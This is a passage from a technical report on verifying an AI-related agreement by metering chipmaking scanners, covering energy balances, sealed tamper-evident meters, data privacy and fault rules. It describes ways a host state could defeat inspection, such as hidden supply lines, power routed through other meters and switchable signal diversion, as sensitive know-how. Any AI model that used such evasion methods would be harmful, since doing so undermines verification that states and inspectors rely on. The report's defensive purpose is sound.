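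Losses add more uncertainty. In British electricity networks, the uncertainty in annual losses is 0.15 to 0.3 percent of the energy distributed, according to figures that Parshall cites. The same percentage would be 150 to 300 kW in this fab, although losses on a single site should be easier to measure.

The host would want to connect the hidden line as high in the network as possible. A cable that left the main switchgear before the first area substation would affect only the energy balance at the boundary, which is the least precise. But a fab has only a few main switchboards, so inspectors could check and seal every outgoing connection on them. Lower down, there are too many connections to check by hand, but the energy balances are precise enough to reveal a single immersion scanner.

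### Ordinary changes in load

A steady meter error matters less if the inspector looks for sudden changes in the gap between the boundary meter and the lower meters. If the boundary meter always reads 200 kW too low, a hidden immersion scanner still adds 160 kW to that gap when it switches on. The two meters at the California Institute of Technology agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, which suggests that good instruments can be this consistent. On a 100 MW load, 0.02 percent is 20 kW.

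The meters are therefore unlikely to be the main limit. Parshall found that ordinary changes in demand on the same campus were much larger than the disagreement between the meters. At a substation meter measuring about 1 MW, these changes made the reading jump by 30 to 53 kW about once a day. A jump of that size could hide a small load being switched on.

Parshall then tried an energy balance on the campus network, subtracting the building and equipment meter readings from the incoming power. The remaining noise was 3.6 to 5.3 kW. With readings averaged over one to two minutes, the balance still jumped by 19 to 24 kW about once a day. An immersion laser switching on at 70 kW would cause a jump about three times as large as those, and a whole immersion scanner would cause one at least six times as large.

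How this would carry over to a much larger fab is uncertain. If a 100 MW fab behaved like 100 separate campus networks with independent noise, the total noise would be ten times that of one network, or 36 to 53 kW, and an immersion scanner would still stand out. But if the noise rose and fell together across the networks, it could reach 360 to 530 kW and hide even an EUV drive laser. Nobody appears to have published such a test in a fab, so inspectors should rely mainly on balances around smaller parts of the network.

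Differences between the meters' clocks also cause errors in the power balance. If a fab's load rises by 1 MW over a minute and two meters' clocks differ by five seconds, the balance is briefly wrong by about 83 kW. Averaging over an hour removes most of this error, but it also hides brief use of the scanner.

### Loads that an energy balance would miss

A hidden load that was already running when the inspector set up the balance would cause no sudden change. Parshall's calculation subtracted a constant of about 77 kW for losses, which was roughly what the transformers should lose, but the constant would also have included any steady unmetered load. In a fab, a constant of that size could hide the laser of an immersion scanner if the laser ran continuously from the start.

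Inspectors could test for this by having the host switch the scanner off completely during planned maintenance while they watch the whole network. If the scanner's sealed meters are already near zero but the unexplained load at the boundary falls by 160 kW, the machine had another supply. Parshall describes a similar method in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where engineers measured hidden cryptocurrency mining by cutting the internet to two villages without warning. The electrical load fell by 3.2 MW, equivalent to about 900 mining machines.

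The host could also supply the scanner through another machine's meter. The power would then appear both at the boundary and in the lower-level readings, so the totals would still match. Parshall assumes that a hidden load could go unnoticed if the declared load around it is at least five times as large. By that rule, hiding an immersion scanner would require a declared load of about 800 kW, and hiding an EUV machine would require about 4.6 MW. The cooling plant, air compressors and cleanroom fans of a 100 MW fab could easily provide 800 kW, and its largest systems might provide 4.6 MW.

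To find such a load, inspectors would have to check whether each large meter's readings fit the equipment it is supposed to serve. For example, a chiller that draws an extra 160 kW only while the immersion scanner's stages are moving would need an explanation. Terminal meters and cable tracing are better protection because they don't depend on noticing such a small change in a large load.

### On-site power generation

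Power generated inside the fab never passes through the grid connection. Parshall excludes off-grid supply from the study but estimates that about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw enough power to conceal a data centre of 20,000 AI chips, and that about half of them generate their own power. At a fab with its own gas turbines, inspectors would have to meter the output of every generator as well as the grid connection.

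Fuel records would provide only a rough check. A turbine's efficiency changes with temperature and load, so a 0.16 percent increase in fuel use would not reveal an immersion scanner. Power plants in the United States also have to report their generation each month, which gives outsiders some evidence, but inspectors could not rely on such reports from a host state that was itself breaking the agreement.

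Solar panels are easier to see, since supplying an average of 160 kW would take roughly 1 MW of panels, or about 5,000 square metres. But their changing output can make the balance less precise. On the campus network, one board served solar panels and other equipment. Parshall had to count only 58 percent of its reading and could not explain why. When the reading was counted in full, the balance swung by about 30 kW in either direction. An inspector who found a similar discrepancy in a fab would have to trace the wiring before using the balance to clear a scanner.

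## How could both sides trust the meters?

The inspector has to leave the meters for months at a time in a building the host controls, and the host has to accept an outsider's instruments on some of its most valuable machines. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for decades, and most of their methods could also work for scanner meters, including sealed enclosures, digitally signed readings and agreed procedures for faults. These methods protect a reading well once the meter has recorded it, but they are weaker against a host that interferes with what the sensors measure, so inspectors would have to keep testing the sensors too.

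### Installing a meter

Nobody appears to have published an installation procedure for a scanner, but the IAEA's guide to hosting inspections describes how the agency fits unattended sensors at nuclear sites. On an EUV system, a similar installation might go like this:

1. The host's engineers review the meter's design and confirm that it will not affect the scanner's operation or safety.
2. During scheduled maintenance, electricians switch off the power and fit a current transformer around each incoming cable, close to the machine's terminals. A split-core transformer opens like a bracelet, so they don't have to disconnect the cable.
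3. Technicians clamp a flow sensor to each cooling-water branch and put temperature sensors into pockets in the pipes. If the host is replacing a section of pipe anyway, they can fit an in-line flow sensor instead.
4. They run the sensor wires through metal conduit to a cabinet in the sub-fab. The cabinet holds the meter, its memory and its batteries.
5. The meter generates a secret digital key, which it uses to sign every batch of readings.
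6. The inspector checks the meter against a portable reference instrument while the scanner exposes wafers, idles and sleeps.
7. The inspector seals the sensors, conduit and cabinet, and photographs them.

The signature is a number that the meter calculates from the readings and its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the readings came from that meter and that nobody has changed them since. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) similarly describes verification machines that each have their own private key. A scanner meter should also sign the time and a running count, so that the host cannot delete a batch or pass off last month's readings as today's.

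The meter can store all its measurements on site. Ten measurements a second, at 8 bytes each, add up to about 2.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The meter could draw its power from the feed it measures, so the host could not cut off the meter without also cutting off the scanner. A battery would keep it recording through a power cut. The IAEA puts a battery in each data module, adds an uninterruptible supply for the whole cabinet, and duplicates the sensors and modules. Its technicians typically replace batteries every two to three years.

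The inspector should recalibrate the meter in place, because sending it to a laboratory would leave a gap in the record. The inspector can test a current transformer by passing a known current through a spare loop of wire in the ring, and can test the temperature sensors by putting both in the same container of water, where any difference between their readings is an error.

### The host's practical objections

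Stopping an NXE:3800E for an eight-hour installation would lose up to 1,840 wafer passes, so the host would want to schedule the work during planned maintenance. Contamination should be easier to avoid, because the meter cabinet can stay in the sub-fab and the flow sensors can stay outside the pipes.

If someone disconnects a current transformer's output while the cable it measures is carrying current, the open ends can develop a dangerous voltage, so the transformers need built-in protection. The IAEA notes that installations often require certified electricians and sometimes a licensed engineer's approval. Its own technicians hold certificates from TÜV, a German technical inspection association.

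ASML does not appear to publish warranty terms for meters installed by third parties. A separate metering box on the incoming cables would leave the scanner unmodified, so ASML would have less reason to object. Putting the meter inside the laser's power cabinet would make a hidden connection harder, but the host would probably need ASML's written approval first.

Scanner engineers also have to open cabinets for repairs, sometimes at short notice. Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel has the same problem, since someone would have to apply and remove seals there almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers letting the operator's staff do this, because sending an inspector every time would be onerous. A fab's staff could likewise notify the inspector, then remove and replace the seals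 themselves, using a type that logs each opening.

### What a seal can detect

A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a cabinet. It leaves evidence that someone has. The IAEA uses several types:

| Seal | How it works | Main weakness on a scanner meter |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | A wire loop closes inside a cap with unique scratches and solder marks | The inspector has to take it to headquarters to check it |
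| Adhesive | The material deforms visibly when someone peels it off | Suitable for only about 24 hours |
| Passive fibre-optic | Plastic fibres form a random pattern, which the inspector photographs | Does not record when someone opened it |
| Electronic fibre-optic | Light pulses check the loop about eight times a second | Needs new batteries about every two years |

The IAEA checks about 20,000 metal cap seals a year, according to its equipment handbook. The agency's *Small device big effect* explains that an inspector first examines the wire and enclosure, then cuts the wire and takes the seal back for verification. IAEA staff say in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) that checking seals in the field could make inspectors' work more timely. The agency has since adopted a successor to the metal cap seal that inspectors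 can verify on site.

Inspectors need to know when a seal was opened because a scanner can process many wafers between visits. Suppose an inspector visits every 30 days and finds a broken passive seal. The host could have opened it at any time since the last visit, and an NXE:3800E could have made 165,600 passes in that period, enough for about 8,000 finished wafers at 20 EUV passes each. An electronic seal would narrow the period in doubt to the minutes or hours when the loop was open.

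The IAEA's electronic seal is also hard to defeat. Its optical fibre is 9 micrometres thick, and the agency knows of no way to splice it in the eighth of a second between pulses. Switches and a fine wire mesh inside the housing detect opening or drilling. The seal then erases its secret keys, using a separate battery that lasts about ten years.

A host could cut through the back of the cabinet without touching the seal. The IAEA therefore inspects the whole enclosure, including the welds, and can map a container's surface with a laser to find places where someone has cut and rewelded it. A small cabinet with few joints is easier to check. It should stand where the inspector can see every side.

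### Planning for a capable host

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation by staff of Sandia National Laboratories and the IAEA, gives the most useful account of what a host might attempt. Tolk and Zendel assume a state that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. The state can practise on a copy of the equipment, make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures, and reach every cable outside the sealed parts. They say that if the IAEA has not protected its equipment against such an adversary, it cannot know whether anyone has ever tampered with the equipment.

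The main precaution is to authenticate data before the host can reach it. A scanner meter would have to convert the sensors' signals into numbers and sign them inside the sealed enclosure. It should also record continuously, because Tolk and Zendel warn that a state could detect when equipment is taking a triggered measurement from its stray electromagnetic signals.

The "Six Layers" report on AI verification, by Baker and colleagues, applies similar ideas to power sensors on AI chips. They distinguish tamper-evident packaging, which the inspector checks for damage, from tamper-proof packaging, which they consider much harder to build. Inspectors would read the devices' logs on site under the host's supervision, and tamper-evident cameras might watch the equipment. The IAEA already uses cameras with long-lasting batteries, sealed housings and three layers of cryptographic protection. In a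 fab, the host would probably insist that a camera see only the meter cabinet.

Tamper-evident packaging should be enough for a scanner meter, because the inspector can treat the affected readings as unverified if the enclosure is broken. But Baker and colleagues still list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the field's open engineering problems, and they acknowledge that dedicated security hardware has a poor record. Until someone has built a scanner meter and tried to defeat it, inspectors would need to visit more often. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

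### Sharing a meter with the host

Many fabs presumably have their own power meters, and sharing one would save money and avoid another installation. But under Tolk and Zendel's rules, the host could not open the shared meter without an inspector present, and the inspectorate would have to install every software update. Tolk and Zendel also warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible, so an existing fab meter might be a poor candidate for sharing.

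The order in which the two sides exchange data also matters. If the host saw the inspector's readings before submitting its exposure log, it could leave out just enough wafers to stay within the meter's margin of error. Tolk and Zendel therefore recommend withholding measurements until the operator has submitted its declaration. In 2009, the IAEA introduced an automated system that checks an operator's encrypted declaration and then releases the agency's data.

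This precaution would help only partly on a scanner, because the host could install its own accurate meter beside the inspector's and learn the load almost as well. But the host would not know whether the inspector's meter reads slightly high or low, so inspectors should keep the detailed calibration results to themselves.

### False readings behind an intact seal

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the meter's data, but the meter would also sign a false measurement. The table lists some ways a host could cause a false measurement. The percentages for electricity assume that the load divides evenly between the cables or phases.

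| Interference | Effect on the reading | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One of four parallel cables runs outside the current transformer | Electricity reads 25% low | Trace the cables, then switch on a known load |
| A wire diverts half of the current transformer's output | Electricity reads 50% low | Inspect the conduit and pass a test current through the ring |
| One of three voltage connections fails | Electricity reads about 33% low | Record each voltage separately |
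| Something cools the return-water sensor by 1 °C | Heat reads 10% low if the true rise is 10 °C | Test both sensors in the same water |
| A signal generator replaces a sensor | The host can choose the reading | Compare a duplicate sensor and test without notice |

Constant interference would do the host little good, because a steady proportional error largely cancels when readings are compared with reference measurements from the same meter. The host would need interference it could switch on and off. To make an EUV scanner that draws 910 kW while exposing appear to be in sleep mode at 510 kW, the host would have to divert 44 percent of the signal during exposure only.

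An announced calibration might miss such a switch, because the host would turn it off before the inspector arrived. An unannounced test is better, and the inspector could do one by connecting a portable 100 kW heater downstream of the meter and checking whether the reading rises by 100 kW. To avoid detection between visits, the host would also have to falsify the heat meter's readings at the same times and by matching amounts.

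### What the readings reveal about the fab

The host has the opposite fear, that the meter will reveal business secrets. Readings every second or two could show how long the scanner spends on each wafer, and so roughly how much light a layer needs. Hourly totals would show breakdowns, repairs and slow shifts. Competitors, customers and investors would value this information.

A rival could combine the readings with public data to estimate a fab's yield, the share of its chips that work. Suppose a fab makes a million EUV passes a year, with 20 passes per wafer and room for 60 large chips on each wafer. It could process 50,000 wafers, enough for 3 million chips. If the company sells 1.5 million, its yield may be around 50 percent. Test wafers, unsold stock and uncertainty about the number of passes would make the estimate rough, but the rival could still learn a lot from changes over time.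 A growing number of long requalification periods would also suggest trouble with the machines.

The simplest remedy is to give the inspector less detail, but this makes small violations harder to detect. The next table shows this for one secret eight-hour shift on an NXE:3800E, which would produce 1,840 passes. As in the earlier examples, it assumes a baseline load of 860 kW and an extra 400 kW during exposure.

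| What the inspector receives | What it reveals about the business | Rise caused by the secret shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings a second | Pace of individual wafers | 400 kW, possibly with a wafer rhythm |
| Hourly totals | Breakdowns and shift patterns | 400 kW, or 47% of the baseline |
| Daily totals | Long stoppages and busy days | 133 kW, or 16% |
| Weekly totals | Broad changes in output | 19 kW, or 2.2% |
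| Monthly totals | Average use | 4.4 kW, or 0.5% |

Daily totals look like a reasonable compromise for detecting whole shifts. Monthly totals would hide a shift if the baseline could be wrong by even 1 percent. Delaying the data by several months would make it less valuable to competitors without reducing its accuracy, but the inspector would discover violations later.

### Yes/no answers and sealed records

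The meter could also analyse detailed readings internally and give the inspector only a yes/no answer. Baker and colleagues describe this as the minimum output for a compliance test, and suggest allowing more information if a result needs clarification. For a scanner, the meter would need the host's exposure log as well as the load readings. It could then report each month whether the two matched.

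A yes/no answer reveals very little about the business and need not make the test less sensitive. But the inspector could not see how close the result was to the threshold or rerun the test after finding a mistake in the baseline. If the host received an answer every day, it could hide a few more wafers each time until it learned the threshold. To prevent this, the inspector would have to delay sharing the results or share them less often.

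Keeping the detailed readings in sealed storage at the fab would solve part of this problem. Each hour, the meter would give the inspector a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the reading that doesn't reveal it. As Harack and colleagues explain, a verifier can later choose a small fraction of such records to open and use the codes to check whether anyone has changed them.

The meter would have to combine each reading with a random number before calculating the code. An hourly total below 1,300 kWh, recorded to the nearest 0.1 kWh, has only about 13,000 possible values. Without the random number, a computer could try all of them almost instantly and find the one that matched the code.

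Opening a small sample of the log can reveal widespread cheating. If the host had falsified 5 percent of the year's hours, an inspector who opened 60 hours at random, less than 1 percent of the year, would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false hour, provided that a false hour is recognisable. If the host had falsified only 1 percent of the hours, the inspector would need to open about 300 for the same chance. In that 1 percent, the host could make roughly 20,000 secret passes, enough for 1,000 wafers at 20 passes each.

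### Could the meter contain a hidden device?

Limiting the data a meter officially reports does not help if the meter also contains a secret radio or microphone. Baker and colleagues consider espionage and sabotage, and recommend simple, open designs that all parties have vetted or perhaps developed together. The host could scan the meters before installation and keep them disconnected from the internet. This would make it hard for a meter to transmit secrets and prevent anyone from sending a command to many meters at once.

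The host could also dismantle a random sample of the meters, a right that Baker and colleagues suggest giving to data-centre owners. If 20 of 100 meters contained a hidden transmitter, dismantling ten would find at least one with about 90 percent probability. If only one meter did, the chance would fall to 10 percent. The inspector should therefore bring spare meters and let the host choose which to dismantle and where to install the rest, so that nobody can assign a modified meter to a particular scanner.

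This remedy reveals some of the design to the host, although Tolk and Zendel already assume that a state could obtain a copy. The inspector should never install a meter that the host has opened, because the host could have altered it. Each meter also needs a different key, so that extracting one would not compromise the others.

Inspectors' visits need limits as well. Under the IAEA's managed-access rules, a host can specify a route that keeps inspectors away from sensitive equipment. At one site, security staff checked inspectors' photographs with them for sensitive details. A fab could cover a scanner's screens and nearby tools, as long as the inspector could still see the meter and follow the cables.

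All this would take time to negotiate and build. Harack and colleagues note that work on the verification equipment for the 1987 missile treaty began years before the signing.

### Broken seals and missing data

Some faults will be innocent. A water leak might force staff to open a sealed cabinet before an inspector can arrive, or an electrician might unplug the wrong cable. The IAEA asks operators to report accidental and intentional seal damage, and some operators label the agency's cables and circuit breakers in two languages to prevent mistakes. Even so, failed seals are a common cause of anomalies at nuclear sites, and checking the nuclear material again can be slow and expensive.

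Meters would fail regularly at a fab with many scanners. The IAEA typically designs components of its unattended systems to run for more than 150 months (12.5 years) between failures. At that rate, 100 scanners with two meters each would have about 16 meter failures a year. If each repair took 30 days and the failures were independent, both meters on the same scanner would be out of service at once only about once a decade. The chance of two such double failures in one year would be about 0.5 percent, so an inspector who saw two would have good reason to investigate.

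An agreement that caps use could count any hour without a valid reading as an hour of full-speed exposure. A six-hour gap on an NXE:3800E would then use up 1,380 passes of the host's allowance. The host would have no reason to create gaps, but it would also be penalized for faults in the inspector's equipment. A fair rule would accept a reading from the second meter, or let the host show from other evidence that the scanner was off.

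A power cut should not leave a gap in the readings if the meter's battery works, because the meter would keep running and record no load. If the meter lost power while the scanner kept running, the host would need to explain how. A short gap matters less for a scanner in cold shutdown, because an EUV machine that was cold shortly before and after the gap could not have warmed up, exposed wafers and cooled down during it.

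Whichever side controlled the cause of a problem should have to explain it. The host should explain an opened cabinet, an interrupted supply or unannounced work near the sensors. The inspector should explain a flat battery or a failed component, unless there are signs that the host caused it, for example by overheating the cabinet. In either case, the inspector would repeat the reference measurements before relying on the meter again.

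If the explanation is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector escalate gradually, first asking for clarification, then investigating the site more closely, and then requesting more detailed data than the agreement normally allows. For a scanner, this could mean opening the sealed hourly readings for the days around the gap. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the machine stop during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, because a host could otherwise combine many small, excusable incidents into a large violation.
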